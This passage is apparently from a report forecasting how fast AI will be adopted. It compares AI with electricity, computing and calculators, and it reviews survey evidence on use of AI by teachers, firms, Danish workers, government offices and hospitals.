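Longer historical comparisons suggest that diffusion is speeding up. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and that the lag was shorter for newer technologies. This lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, so it doesn't include the time organisations then take to change. Esposito and Zhang's dates show less acceleration. They put the first usable product fourteen years after the breakthrough for electricity, and six years after it for both computing and AI. Computing and AI then each took about four years to go from that product to a mass standard, such as the IBM PC or ChatGPT. By these dates, AI reached a mass standard no faster than computing did, though three technologies are too few to establish a trend.

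Electricity is also Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a technology that arrived long before it changed how people worked. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electric power hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factories saw large gains only after their owners rearranged the buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, because people and organisations have to change how they work even when the software is free and instantly available. The uneven use of chatbots around the world supports this distinction between availability and use. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts use above 50% of the population in some countries but probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

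RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the two sides of the dispute are often forecasting different things. The "rapid diffusion" position rests mainly on future systems that would adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and remove obstacles to their own use, while competition pushed companies and governments to adopt them. The "slow diffusion" position is that regulation, legal liability, public opposition and the need for physical equipment would hold adoption back however capable the systems became.

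Sarma and colleagues find the present evidence mixed. In one experiment, management consultants did more and better work with GPT-4 on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. In another, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. That trial tested tools from 2025, which are out of date, so it is weak evidence of how much AI now helps programmers. Still, the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is a reason for caution about surveys in which teachers estimate how many hours AI has saved them.

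They doubt that gradual evidence will settle the question, because a slow start is compatible with both positions. Electricity also spread slowly at first, and it transformed industry. Observing how obstacles to adoption affect much more capable systems would be more informative. Schools would be a reasonable place to look, since millions of people have already used AI there while rules and training lagged years behind.

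### Why the past could mislead

A forecaster can choose past cases to suit the answer they want. Students brought both calculators and phones into school, but tests eventually required some types of calculator, while most schools ended up banning phones in class. The choice of case matters even for a single technology. English examination boards allowed calculators about six years after they went on sale, and the SAT did so after 22. Counting from ChatGPT's release, AI would be allowed in examinations in 2028 on England's timeline and in 2044 on the SAT's. Any forecast based on so few cases should therefore have a wide range.

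Reich bases his expectations for AI on past predictions about classroom technology and on interviews with 120 teachers and students. Besides Edison's prediction, he cites business scholar Clayton Christensen's forecast in *Disrupting Class* that half of secondary-school courses would be online by 2019, at a third of the cost. Reich expects AI to bring modest benefits, mostly to affluent schools. All his examples are forecasts that failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. Christensen's is the most useful warning because he extended an S-curve from a very small starting share. The AI forecasts above start from much larger shares, which makes them less fragile, but they could still be wrong about where adoption will level off.

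*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, raises a different objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that even a slow transformation can differ in kind from those brought by past technologies. This is a fair point about how large the effects will be, but it doesn't change a forecast of how many teachers will use AI in 2028 unless AI also spreads in a new way.

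AI might spread faster than earlier classroom technologies because, unlike the basic calculator, it improves as it spreads. A school's AI policy written this year may be outdated by next year. But school computers also changed, from being used to learn BASIC to being used to browse the web, and teachers were still slow to use them in lessons. The past year was a small, direct test of whether improvement speeds up the adoption of AI. AI systems became considerably more capable between 2025 and 2026, but the share of American teachers using them stayed the same. Existing users may have done more with AI as it improved, but not many other teachers started using it. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, so a forecast for 2030 has to allow for AI systems with very different capabilities.

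The most serious objection is that AI could help schools adopt it. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) credits the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI may work out how to use a new technology, as skilled workers once did. A projector could not do this, but a chatbot can draft a school's AI policy, turn it into a training course and rewrite a unit of homework in an afternoon. In Campos and Singleton's model, this lowers the cost of integration, and small districts should gain most because that cost burdens them most.

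But much of the past delay came from disagreement, which a chatbot can't settle for a school. Faster drafting would not have shortened the state school chiefs' debate over calculators in 1988. A school board still has to vote, and parents can still sue. Self-installation should therefore speed up training and written policies more than acceptance in examinations. If more than 85% of schools have a written policy by the winter of 2028–29, that would be evidence that the objection is right and that predictions based on earlier technologies underestimate how quickly institutions adapt.

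The forecasts could also be too high, because a logistic curve can't show a fall in AI use. In Roman and Bertolotti's model, too much investment in connected technologies produces erratic booms and busts, and they warn that a bust could bring a new "AI winter", a period of low funding and interest. The model is theoretical, and the bust it reproduces is in sales of NFTs, digital collectibles that few people needed for their work. Teachers could keep using chatbots after a crash, but free versions might become scarcer.

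### Firms, hospitals and government

Workers, like students, have adopted AI ahead of their institutions. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, while about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of the year. The gap is similar across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, reports that 36.8% of individuals and more than 75% of students aged 16 and over used generative AI in 2025, compared with just over 20% of firms.

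These gaps overstate how far employers are behind. A survey of firms gives a bakery with five staff the same weight as a bank with fifty thousand, so small businesses dominate the total. The result also depends on how the question is worded. Esposito and Zhang report that 10% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in October 2025. A month later the Census Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share was 17%.

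The trend within each question is more reliable. The share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025 on the old question, and from 17% in November 2025 to 24% in October 2026 on the new one. These trends imply that going from 10% to 90% of firms would take 8.6 and 9.3 years respectively, close to the roughly nine years for training teachers. If the current pace holds, half of American firms will be using AI by early 2029. A reasonable range is 2028 to 2033, where the late end allows for executives' own low expectations. In a survey of seven countries between May and July 2026, described by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, only a net 4% of firms expected to start using AI within three years. Firms in most of those countries, including the United States, expected to use less generative AI.

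Employers strongly influence their workers' use of AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in eleven occupations that AI can help with, including teaching. The table compares workers in the same occupation and of similar age, gender and experience.

| What the employer did about chatbots | Workers who had used one at work |
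|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided one, without encouragement or training | 57% |
| Gave training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Encouragement costs almost nothing, and it was associated with more use than either software or training. But managers may have encouraged chatbots because their staff were already enthusiastic, which would make encouragement look more effective than it is. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern after controlling for the firm's size, age and productivity and for each worker's tasks, and when they relied on colleagues' descriptions of the employer's policy. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The result suggests that a school principal could increase the number of AI users as much by telling staff they may use AI, and for what, as by buying a software licence.

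Daily use was much rarer, at 28% of workers where employers took all three measures and 7% where they did nothing. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users earned no more than similar workers who had not adopted chatbots, and their hours were no different. The study could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Yet 10% of Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

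Government offices may not lag far behind companies in this kind of casual use. In the Danish survey, private workplaces were only about four percentage points more likely than public ones to encourage chatbots. A worker's occupation predicted encouragement far better than any observed characteristic of the employer. An official and a company employee who both write reports will probably take up AI at similar speeds.

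Narayanan and Kapoor examined about fifty uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, including tools for assessing the risk of crime and child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, made by the health-software company Epic. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

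A nurse can start using a chatbot to draft letters this week, much as a teacher can use one to write a quiz. Letting AI decide which patients to treat first is more like allowing it in an examination, because the institution has to answer for the result. Hospitals have good reason to test tools that make such decisions for years, and regulators often require it. If hospitals follow the pattern in schools, these uses would come ten years or more after most staff had begun using AI for paperwork. Better systems could shorten the testing, but a hospital would still need to show that a tool works on its own patients.
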